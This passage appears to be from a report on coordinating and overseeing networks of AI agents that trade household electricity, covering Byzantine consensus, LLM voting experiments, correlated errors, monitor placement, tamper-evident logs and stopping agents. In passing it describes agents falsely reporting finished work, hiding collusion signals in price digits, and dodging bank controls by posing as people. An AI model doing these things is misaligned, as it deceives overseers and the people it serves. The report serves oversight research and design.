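The ten homes' agents have to reach the same decision before the homes can accept an issuer, set a common price or stop trading with home 4. With no server to announce a decision, the agents have to reach it by exchanging messages, even though some of them may be faulty or dishonest. They can also agree on something false, so whether a group can agree and whether it can catch its errors are separate questions.

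### What consensus requires

Consensus means that a group settles on one decision. A method for reaching it must ensure that honest agents never make conflicting decisions and that each of them eventually decides. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, because agents can avoid conflict by waiting forever or decide at once by following their own preferences. Definitions usually add that the outcome must be something an honest agent proposed, which rules out a method that always picks zero regardless of what the agents propose.

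The difficulty comes from Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers. The term covers agents that are dishonest, hacked or accidentally faulty.

In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so three agents can't tolerate even one. Suppose homes 1, 2 and 3 are voting on whether to accept an issuer. Home 2 tells home 1 that it votes yes, but home 3 tells home 1 that home 2 voted no. Home 1 can't tell whether home 2 gave them different votes or home 3 is misreporting home 2's vote, because it would receive the same messages in both cases. A fourth home could also report what home 2 told it, and home 1 could then follow the majority.

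Ten homes can tolerate three Byzantine agents (3 × 3 + 1 = 10). A single bad update from maker B or maker C could make three gateways Byzantine at once, which is exactly the limit. But a bad update from maker A could make four Byzantine, which would take 13 homes to tolerate (3 × 4 + 1 = 13).

Signatures help, because home 1 can ask to see the "no" that home 2 supposedly signed. If home 2 has signed both answers, the two messages show that it contradicted itself. A group that signs its messages can tolerate more Byzantine agents as long as every message arrives within a known time. Household internet connections don't guarantee that, and when delays are unpredictable, even signed methods need 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Three Byzantine agents is therefore a sensible number for the street to plan for.

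The links between agents matter too. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, cite a further condition for groups in which agents can't all contact each other directly. The number of Byzantine agents must be less than half the smallest number of agents whose loss could cut the network in two. Applied to the ways of connecting ten homes, without signatures, this gives:

| Arrangement | Smallest loss that could split the network | Byzantine agents it can tolerate |
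|---|---|---|
| One hub | 1 home | 0 |
| Three local leaders | 1 home | 0 |
| Ring | 2 homes | 0 |
| Three partners each | 3 homes | 1 |
| Everyone to everyone | No loss splits it | 3 |

The hub and the local leaders needed the fewest messages to share offers, but neither arrangement can tolerate a single Byzantine agent. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f Byzantine agents. To tolerate three, the homes need at least four rounds, or 360 messages if each home writes to all nine others in every round.

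### One round of a filter

If the homes only need to agree approximately on a number, they can use a simpler method. Each agent collects everyone's values, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest.

Suppose the homes want a common price for the next half-hour slot. Homes 1 to 7 are honest and propose 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. Homes 8, 9 and 10 are Byzantine. They tell home 1 that their price is 60 cents and home 2 that it is zero. Each honest home discards the three lowest and three highest of its ten values.

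| | Ten values, in cents | Values it keeps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 60, 60, 60 | 20, 21, 22, 24 | 21.75 |
| Home 2 | 0, 0, 0, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 16, 18, 19, 20 | 18.25 |

The honest homes start up to 8 cents apart. After one round, they are at most 3.5 cents apart, whatever the Byzantine homes send, and further rounds narrow the gap. Without the filter, home 1's average would have been 32 cents and home 2's 14 cents.

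The filter limits the influence of Byzantine agents without removing it. If homes 8, 9 and 10 had all reported a plausible 24 cents to everyone, each honest home would have arrived at 21.75 cents, although the honest average was 20. The filter also discards honest values and doesn't identify which homes reported false values.

### Language-model agents as voters

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests groups of agents on a very easy agreement problem. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

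The agents ran on one of two open models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6 per cent of runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Warning agents that some of them might be Byzantine, when none were, cut the larger model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

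Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running the larger model. Up to three would be within the classical limit, but a single one was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups rarely settled on a bad number. They mostly ran out of time, which failed the requirement to decide eventually. Running out of time would do little harm if the street were setting a price, because the homes could buy from their suppliers. It would do more harm in a vote on excluding home 4, which could keep trading in the meantime.

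Some of these failures may come from the game's rules. The honest agents were told that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which a Byzantine agent could always prevent. With four Byzantine agents among twelve, a vote to stop also needed all eight honest agents, unless a Byzantine agent joined them.

Anand and Pappas removed the vote on stopping. Their game runs for a fixed number of rounds and succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end. The 15 honest agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. With 15 honest agents, the classical limit is seven Byzantine ones, since the total of 22 equals 3 × 7 + 1.

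The agents often failed well within that limit. In one set of tests, with ten runs for each number of Byzantine agents, they agreed seven times with no Byzantine agents, once with two and three times with four. With six, they never agreed, even when the game lasted 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

These failures are consistent with the classical proof, which shows that a reliable method exists. Agents have to follow that method to benefit from it, and Anand and Pappas only told theirs to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. If the proposals form two clusters, a model can reasonably move towards either, and 15 agents with some randomness in their output may not all choose the same one. The averaging formula brings honest agents closer together in every round, which a written instruction to cooperate doesn't guarantee.

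Anand and Pappas then had software filter out the extreme numbers before the agents saw them. The language models still chose their next numbers, but they now agreed in close to 100 per cent of runs. The filter worked without an exact count of the Byzantine agents. When it always discarded six numbers from each end, the agents agreed in all ten runs with four, two or no Byzantine agents. Without the filter, they had agreed in only six of ten runs with no Byzantine agents, so part of the benefit probably came from narrowing the honest agents' choices.

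The opponents were weak, however, because they were told to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers automatically, and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. They also tested a network in which agents could reach only some of the others. In that network, unfiltered agents already agreed in most runs with up to four Byzantine agents, so the filter added little.

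If the decision is a single number, ordinary software could do the whole calculation and leave the language model out. Written answers are harder to filter because they have no lowest and highest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the order of numbers with each agent's own judgement:

1. Each agent answers the question and uses its model to score the answer from 0 to 1.
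2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs, with instructions to solve the problem independently first.
3. It discards up to three of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers and either revises its own or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for six rounds. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier method in which agents report their confidence and give more weight to each other's confident answers. Most tests used four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary. The adversary sent an answer to a different question and claimed to be certain of it. The test in the last row of the table used four strong agents and three adversaries. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the ranges cover different networks.

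| Questions | Honest models | One strong agent before any exchange | Honest majority, own scoring | Honest majority, reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 | 77–81 | 78–79 | 38–49 |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 83–85 | 77–83 | 17–27 |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68–69 | 73–75 | 47–50 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B | 74–78 | 77–83 | 0 |
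| HMMT-25, a harder competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 93 | 10 |

Reported confidence is a poor basis for trust, since one agent that always claimed certainty could ruin the group's answers. The final vote in Symphony has a similar weakness because agents score themselves.

With their own scoring, honest agents lost little but didn't always gain. The small Qwen models improved by talking to each other. The four GPT-5.6-sol agents had every answer right before they talked, but their majority was right only 93 per cent of the time afterwards, so agents this strong would have done better to ignore their peers.

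That last test had three adversaries among seven agents, one more than the classical limit. The classical proof still holds, because these agents never had to settle on a single decision and could each work out whether an answer was right. Homes choosing between two acceptable issuers have no single right answer to work out.

Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. Their method also requires many model runs. Each agent needs one to start and two more in every round, or 13 over six rounds. At a minute per run, a single question would occupy a gateway for 13 minutes of a half-hour slot.

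### From simulation to gateways

In the two number games, every message arrived before the next round began. On the street, a home that hasn't replied may be dishonest, unplugged or slow, and its neighbours can't tell which. The Byzantine agents in all three experiments also sent the same message to everyone, so the experiments didn't test agents that send different messages to different peers, the behaviour that makes Byzantine agents so difficult in theory. Real groups could therefore do worse than these results suggest.

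Newer models could do better. Llama-3.2 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and only Lee and colleagues tested a model close to the current frontier. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, going from 8 to 14 billion parameters more than quadrupled the success rate, so the strongest models of late 2026 may find it easy. But a Byzantine agent with a better model would also be harder to spot, and nobody in these experiments tested strong honest agents against equally strong, inventive opponents.

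The best current models are too large for a household gateway. The older results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, close to what a gateway can run, so they may be representative in model size, though not in quality of training. They don't show how such a model would behave on a gateway after compression, with slow responses and neighbouring gateways that drop out halfway through a round. All honest agents in the number games also ran the same model, whereas the street's gateways come from three makers.

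### Peer debate compared with an orchestrator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five ways of organising agents to find out whether an orchestrator catches more errors than peers do. They later expanded the study to 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research and programming. Tools, instructions and computing budgets were the same throughout.

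The best-known result comes from a measure called error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers that debate with each other, and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator.

| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Works alone | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | Three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
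| Peer debate | Three agents exchange views for three rounds and seek a consensus | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | One agent directs three others and checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between the other agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The three independent agents never communicate, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them, so a mistake by any of them can go straight into the result. The figure for independent agents therefore doesn't apply to peers, which communicate, or to voting, which compares outputs.

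Error amplification estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce during a run. It doesn't count wrong answers. Kim and colleagues define a separate ratio for failed tasks, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table shows that ratio calculated from the average success rates, which gives slightly lower values. By either calculation, independent agents fail somewhat more often than one agent, but nowhere near 17 times as often.

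Peers solved about as many tasks as agents under an orchestrator but caught slightly fewer errors. Agents working alone contradicted themselves in 12.3 to 18.7 per cent of cases. Debate among peers reduced this to 11.5 per cent, and an orchestrator reduced it to 9.1 per cent. Agents working alone forgot earlier information at rates of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent with debate and 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator.

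The kind of task mattered more than whether there was an orchestrator. In financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, peers scored 61 per cent, an orchestrated team 63 and a single agent 35. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, peers scored 33 and an orchestrated team 28, while a single agent scored 57. The most reliable finding was that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, a mark that single agents will pass on more kinds of task as models improve.

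Error amplification is weak evidence for central control. Kim and colleagues used one value per arrangement for all six sets of tasks, and the measure by itself did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of coordination. The agents were also honest, mostly worked in threes and used commercial models over the internet. The study didn't test a faulty or hacked orchestrator, which could do more damage than any one peer.

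### Votes and shared errors

Symphony and several similar systems end with a vote, and how well it catches errors depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. If nine agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least five of them are wrong on about 2 per cent of questions. If the votes pass through three local leaders who each report only their own group's verdict, the figure is 3 per cent, because the leaders' reports leave out how close each vote was. If all nine agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

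Partly shared errors are enough to remove most of the benefit of a majority vote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared errors as an occasional failure that affects every agent at once. Suppose all nine agents are wrong together on 10 per cent of questions, and on the rest each is wrong independently 11 per cent of the time. Each agent is then wrong on about 20 per cent of questions overall. The majority is wrong on about 10 per cent, almost entirely because of the shared failures, and adding a thousand more agents of the same kind would not bring that below 10 per cent.

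Copies of one model come closest to sharing all their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open models, each in groups of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics, a single copy was right 34 per cent of the time. In groups of 30, at least one copy was right on 54 per cent of questions, but voting was hardly more accurate than a single copy. Copies of a model tend to favour the same answer, so when that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

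Discussion helped more than voting. Accuracy in groups of five rose from 34 to 62 per cent when agents could read each other's answers and revise their own. But having one peer helped as much as having 29. The models had to give an answer before explaining it, so much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 per cent. All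 nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected from independent errors.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more voters with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but Kohli's other tests gave similar results.

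The problem also appears in questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

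Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that, on open-ended questions, the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. But in the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

More accurate models don't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors. Two models in the study came from different companies and had no publicly stated link, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed.

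On the street, suppose each maker installs its own model, all gateways from one maker make the same mistakes, and each model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other two. The blocs have four, three and three votes, so any two of them form a majority of the ten. The vote is wrong whenever at least two models are wrong, which happens 10.4 per cent of the time, the same error rate as a vote among three independent gateways. If all three makers have built on the same open-weight model, the error rate could be close to 20 per cent.

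A check that doesn't depend on similar models is worth more than extra votes. An ordinary program could check a calculation, and a measurement could check a claim about the physical world. For example, one signed meter reading is better evidence than nine agents' opinions about whether home 4 delivered 3 kilowatt-hours. Voting is more useful for choices that have no correct answer, such as which issuers to accept.

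## What an overseer can see

One signed meter reading can settle whether home 4 delivered its electricity. Finding out what all ten homes were doing at six o'clock is harder. The operator of a central server could look this up in a single log, but on this street each home has its own log and clock, and some of the relevant information is in messages still in transit between homes. An overseer has to ask each home and combine the answers while the agents continue trading.

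### Events without a common clock

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), worked out how much of the order of events machines can establish from their messages alone. One event happened before another in three cases:

1. Both took place on the same machine, and that machine did one before the other.
2. One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
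3. A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if none of these rules orders them, which means neither can have influenced the other. If home 4 lowers its price and home 9 raises its own, and no message links the two changes, an overseer cannot tell from the messages which came first.

Machines can still agree on a single ordered list of events. Each keeps a counter, which it raises between events and attaches to every message. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number, so a cause always has a lower number than its effect. Ties can go to the lower house number. All ten homes can use this list to decide whose offer to take first, but an investigator shouldn't read it as a history, because it orders concurrent events arbitrarily.

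The counters also don't record anything that happens outside the system. Lamport's example is a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request elsewhere. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the call. Synchronised physical clocks can prevent this. A typical crystal clock gains or loses up to about one part in a million, so two gateways could drift apart by 0.17 seconds a day, or 5 seconds in a month without correction. That hardly matters for half-hour slots, but it matters when ordering two sales made in the same second. A dishonest household can also set its clock back.

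### One kilowatt-hour in two homes

Suppose the homes trade credits, each worth one kilowatt-hour from a neighbour's battery. Home 4 has one credit and home 6 has none. An inspector asks both for their balances:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00:01 | Home 4 reports one credit to the inspector |
| 18:00:02 | Home 4 sends the credit to home 6 |
| 18:00:03 | Home 6 receives it |
| 18:00:04 | Home 6 reports one credit to the inspector |

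The inspector counts two kilowatt-hours when there is only one. This looks like another double sale, although both agents behaved correctly. If the inspector had asked home 6 at 18:00:01 and home 4 at 18:00:04, the credit would have seemed to vanish.

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), describe the same problem with a single token that two machines pass back and forth. Their solution uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the machines' ordinary work:

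1. Any home can start a snapshot. It records its balance and sends a marker to every home it is connected to, before it sends them anything else.
2. A home that receives its first marker records its own balance immediately and sends out markers in the same way.
3. On each connection, a home also records any messages that arrive after it has recorded its balance but before that connection's marker. These messages were in transit.

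If home 4 starts a snapshot at 18:00:01, it records one credit and sends the marker before sending the credit. Messages on a connection arrive in the order sent, so home 6 gets the marker first and records a balance of zero, which makes the total one. If home 4 sends the credit before it records its balance, it records zero and the credit reaches home 6 before the marker. The total is still one, because home 6 counts the credit in its balance or, if another home's marker has already made it record that balance, as in transit.

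When all ten homes are directly connected to one another, a snapshot takes 90 markers, one in each direction on each of the 45 connections. The method assumes that no message gets lost and that every home follows the rules. A dishonest home can still record a false balance, but the inspector can rule out timing as the cause of a discrepancy.

A snapshot may show a combination of balances that never existed at one moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could nevertheless have passed through that combination between the start and end of the snapshot. Snapshots are therefore reliable for detecting conditions that last once they arise. If home 4 is waiting for home 6, home 6 for home 9 and home 9 for home 4, a snapshot started later will show the deadlock. Snapshots are less useful for brief conditions, because they could miss a two-second overload on the street's cable or combine two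 bursts of power that never overlapped.

### Where to put a monitor

Overseers don't have to rely on the agents' own accounts. They can also watch the equipment, the network or the services that agents use.

| Place | What an overseer can see | What stays hidden | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, such as a meter or battery | Electricity that actually flowed | The agent's reasons and promises | Readings show when people are at home |
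| Gateway | Instructions, model output, messages and tool use | Dealings between other homes | Almost everything the household tells its agent |
| Network | Which machines communicate, when and how much | The content of encrypted messages | Contacts and daily habits |
| Shared workspace | Everything the agents post | Private messages and unposted work | Members can read each other's entries |
| Outside service, such as payments | Requests and payments that reach it, and whose account they come from | Unpaid dealings and the discussion before a payment | One company learns the household's spending |

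The smallest devices keep little record of past events. A microcontroller may store only its last state, while a gateway can keep a conversation history, according to Rüb and Gerhards. An overseer who wants a sensor's past readings has to arrange to save them elsewhere.

The gateway offers the fullest view, but a monitor there doesn't have to read everything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for company computers that lists which agents a user has installed, used recently or left running. The detector doesn't inspect what people ask the agents, and it can't find agents that run entirely in the cloud. Companies can install it because they own the computers, but on the street each household would have to agree.

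An agent that runs an open-weight model at home is also hidden from the observers that most oversight relies on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that such an agent has no billing relationship with a model provider and that no third party sees what it does. It may still leave traces where it acts, for example in public code repositories. The street's agents would leave traces with the payment service and the grid company.

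An overseer can sometimes compare two narrow records instead of reading the agents' messages. After the double sale, the payment service's records would show that home 4 had been paid for 6 kilowatt-hours, if the payments stated the quantity, and the grid company's meter would show that home 4 had supplied only 3. The comparison fails if the homes pay each other in cash.

### What each design reveals

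The number of gateway logs an overseer has to read depends on how the agents are connected. The overseer can see every message by reading the log at one end of each connection, provided that log is complete and accurate.

With local leaders, an overseer can follow the messages among the ten homes by reading only the three leaders' logs, because every message in this design has a leader at one end. The overseer can't see from these logs how members reached their answers or whether they also contact each other privately. Reading a few members' logs as well would help catch a leader that misreports its group's work.

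When all ten homes deal directly with each other, the overseer needs nine logs, since any two unread homes could trade unnoticed. If each home has only three partners, arranged as in the Petersen graph, six logs are enough. Delegation makes monitoring harder. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has to rely on B's checks of C, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls transitive monitoring. A, B and C may also monitor in different ways, and the paper suggests that a trusted third party could certify B's checks.

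A shared workspace is the easiest of the five designs to watch because an overseer needs only one up-to-date copy of it. However, an agent can post that it has finished a job when it hasn't.

In a market with an auctioneer, an overseer needs only one log to follow the auction itself, but bidders can make side deals outside it. Homes that trade without an auctioneer are as hard to watch as any other peers, and the overseer again needs nine logs.

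When agents follow local rules, there may be no messages to read, so the overseer has to measure their combined effect, for example with one meter on the street's cable. The meter would not show which rule had caused a peak, but it is the least intrusive monitor, because the overseer can learn little about any one home from a total for ten.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Reading logs is of little use if their owners can rewrite them. A hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, makes rewriting detectable. Each log entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

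*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, sequence number, type of entry, H(content))

Home 4 includes its latest signed fingerprint in every message it sends. If it later alters entry 17 of its log, the fingerprints from that entry onwards no longer match the signed ones its neighbours hold. The household can still alter or delete its log, but the neighbours can prove that it did.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that uses such logs to find faulty machines without a central server:

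1. The sender and receiver of a message both log it and sign for it, so neither can later deny it.
2. Each machine has several witnesses, other machines that check it. Its partners pass the signed fingerprints they receive from it to these witnesses.
3. The witnesses demand the log entries that connect the fingerprints. A machine that keeps two versions of its log cannot produce a single chain that fits both.
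4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a correct copy of the machine's software and compare the results with the logged outputs.
5. If a machine doesn't answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does. If they can prove a fault, they mark it as exposed, and any other machine can check the proof.

Suppose home 4 sells to homes 6 and 9 but shows each buyer a log that omits the other sale. The witnesses would expose home 4 when they tried to join the two logs. If home 4 kept both sales in one log, the replay would expose it, provided that the correct software would have refused the second sale.

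PeerReview guarantees that when a fault affects a correct machine, all correct machines eventually expose or permanently suspect either the machine that caused it or another faulty machine that passed on its effects. It also guarantees that a correct machine is never exposed or permanently suspected. A household that only unplugged its gateway can clear itself by reconnecting and answering.

The guarantees rest on six assumptions:

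- The same inputs always make the software produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct machines eventually arrive.
- Nobody can find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.
- Every machine has a signing key tied to a unique identity.
- Witnesses have a correct copy of the software.
- Each machine or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If up to three homes on the street may be Byzantine, the last assumption requires three witnesses per home, because at most two other homes could collude with a Byzantine one. Home 4 should have witnesses from makers B and C, since a bad update from maker A would affect homes 1 to 3 as well as home 4.

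The witnesses detect a fault only after it has affected somebody. They also can't tell whether an input was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, and a sensor that overstates a battery's charge would cause the same problem. Replay doesn't reveal mistakes in the rules themselves either. If maker A's standard software allows double selling, the witnesses' copy will make the same second sale, so they will find nothing wrong.

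The extra traffic and storage are moderate for a small group. In a test based on a day's traffic from a 25-user peer-to-peer email service, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A year's log would take less than 125 gigabytes. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the full guarantee would work for about 130 such machines on 2007 broadband if up to 10 per cent were faulty. Accepting a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault would raise the limit to more than 10,000 machines.

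### Replaying a language model

PeerReview's replay worked on file servers and email because engineers could remove the few sources of chance, for example by logging the number that starts a random sequence. A language model is harder to replay. It usually chooses its words partly at random, and even if the starting number is logged, a different chip or software version can change a word and then everything that follows. A witness might then see a mismatch and accuse an honest agent, so PeerReview would no longer protect correct machines from false accusations.

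Replay would also take a lot of computing time. With three witnesses per home, each gateway would have to repeat the model runs of three neighbours as well as do its own, leaving a quarter of its capacity for its own household. The witnesses would need the agent's full instructions, too. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving sensitive material out of the part that witnesses check, but a household's private plans may be what determined its agent's decision.

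One way round this is to log the model's output as if it were an outside input and replay only the ordinary software around it. The witnesses could then confirm that the gateway carried out the logged output, but not that the model produced it. For the street, checking the log against a written rule looks better than replay. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest this alternative for systems with a formal specification. The rule "Never promise more electricity than the battery holds" would catch the double sale whatever the model's output, and would also catch a bug in maker A's standard software.

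An overseer can check compliance with a rule while protecting privacy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Home 4 could prove that it had kept to the limit without disclosing how full its battery was, though the proof would depend on an accurate battery reading.

### Proposals for visibility since 2024

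Most agents in 2024 used a model in a company's data centre, so the company could see what went in and out. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed that these companies attach identifiers to agents, monitor them in real time and keep activity logs. A real-time filter can stop a harmful action without storing anything, but it catches only problems that software can recognise immediately. Slow or widely spread harm may show up only in logs kept after the agent has stopped running.

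For agents that bypass such companies, Chan and colleagues look to providers of computing power and providers of tools and services. Providers of computing power can notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. Providers of tools and services can refuse agents without trusted identifiers, and only they could reach the ten homes, which rent no computing power. A bank, for instance, could set conditions for any agent that makes payments, though the agent might get round them by using the bank's ordinary website and passing for a person.

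These measures would give a few companies a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring the customers of the main computing providers would mean monitoring much of society, and that users might feel forced to choose agents from approved companies. They don't call for immediate adoption, and suggest beginning with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools and giving investigators only the access they need. Some investigators might see only totals and others might see records without names, while access to identifiable records would require a compelling reason.

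Some of the missing tools now exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an extension of common web login standards that adds credentials for agents and turns permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. It also describes OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA that confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer and routes every connection the agent opens through a supervisor program outside that area. On a gateway, the supervisor would act as a monitor that the agent couldn't alter, though the household still could.

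*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an unknown agent without its operator's cooperation. Somebody who meets the agent online places content where the agent will read it at a known time. The company that hosts the model can then use its logs to link the session to a customer's account. The method could work for the many OpenClaw agents that used commercial models, but not for the street's agents, whose models run locally.

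Tools for recording what agents do have advanced further than tools for acting on the records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports an audit of 63 publicly available artefacts, in which controls on tool use and records of activity were far easier to inspect than arrangements for approval, independent checking, recovery or complaints. Some developers may have them without disclosing them. Where these arrangements are missing, users may have to find and prove errors from the logs when it is too late to intervene.

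### Records that people cannot follow

Even a complete and accurate set of logs may be too much to read. At 90 offers per half-hour slot, the street produces 4,320 messages a day, not counting negotiation. At five seconds each, somebody would need six hours to read them and would find most problems long after the trade. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies speed, scale and interaction between agents as practical obstacles to human oversight. Software has to check the logs first and send a person the few cases that break a rule or look unusual.

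Some messages may also be unintelligible. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents may drift until people can no longer read it, and that agents may hide signals in text that looks ordinary. For example, two sellers on the street could use the last digit of a price to signal that neither should go lower. An overseer could have every digit in the log and still miss the signal. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for prices that move together, which might reveal the arrangement without decoding it. But a cold evening also moves everyone's prices together, so the pattern would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of collusion.

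How useful a view is depends on the reader. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters who build multi-agent systems for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, because the field had not settled what transparency means for such systems. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends choosing what to show according to the task and the user. It also urges organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. For the household in home 9, "paid for 3 kilowatt-hours, received none" is more useful than 4,320 messages, while a grid engineer would need the street's total load.

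### Coordination transparency

Jeremiah Bohr, in "Coordination transparency", which the journal *AI & Society* published in January 2026, argues that overseers are often watching the wrong thing. Existing rules ask for explanations of individual outputs, although some outcomes arise only from the way machines interact. Better control panels can then create an illusion of control. Bohr proposes to oversee the interactions directly, with four components:

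- logs of what agents exchange
- live monitoring of patterns in their coordination
- points at which people can intervene
- boundary conditions for the coordination.

A summary by the company OwnYourAI describes fuel stations that used pricing software. The software affected the market only once all the stations in an area had adopted it, so an audit of one station's prices would have missed the effect. The HOMEBOTS water heaters pose the same problem, and Bohr's argument is convincing on this point.

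According to OwnYourAI, putting the proposal into practice would require more research into its limits and much more institutional capacity, including technical expertise in multi-agent systems that regulators often lack. Hidden signals would also weaken the proposal, because a log of an exchange is useful only to the extent that the overseer can interpret it.

A more basic objection is that live monitoring would create a new centre, though Bohr doesn't want to restore centralised human control. Anyone watching all the street's exchanges live would need a feed from nine of its ten gateways, and would learn a great deal about every household. An overseer could avoid most of this by watching only the load on the cable and the average price, and asking for individual logs when one of them looked wrong. The overseer would miss a private fraud such as the double sale, which changes neither figure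 much, but the cheated household has its own records and good reason to complain.

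## How the system can be stopped or corrected

Suppose the buyers have compared their records and the whole street knows that home 4 sold the same electricity twice. The neighbours want somebody to stop it, which could mean five different things:

- Stop one agent: home 4's gateway makes no more trades.
- Stop the group: all ten agents stop trading until somebody finds the cause.
- Isolate a part: maker A's four homes, which share the same software, lose contact with the other six.
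- Undo an action: home 9 gets its money back.
- Update every copy: all of maker A's gateways receive software that refuses to sell the same power twice.

Unplugging a gateway stops only one agent, and maker A's updates reach only four. An agent's actions can often be only partly undone. Home 4 can refund the 60 cents, but home 9 has already bought the missing electricity from its supplier, perhaps at a higher price, so it also needs compensation.

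The requirements depend on how the agents divide their work.

| Design | Stop one agent | Stop the group | Isolate a part | Undo an action | Update every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
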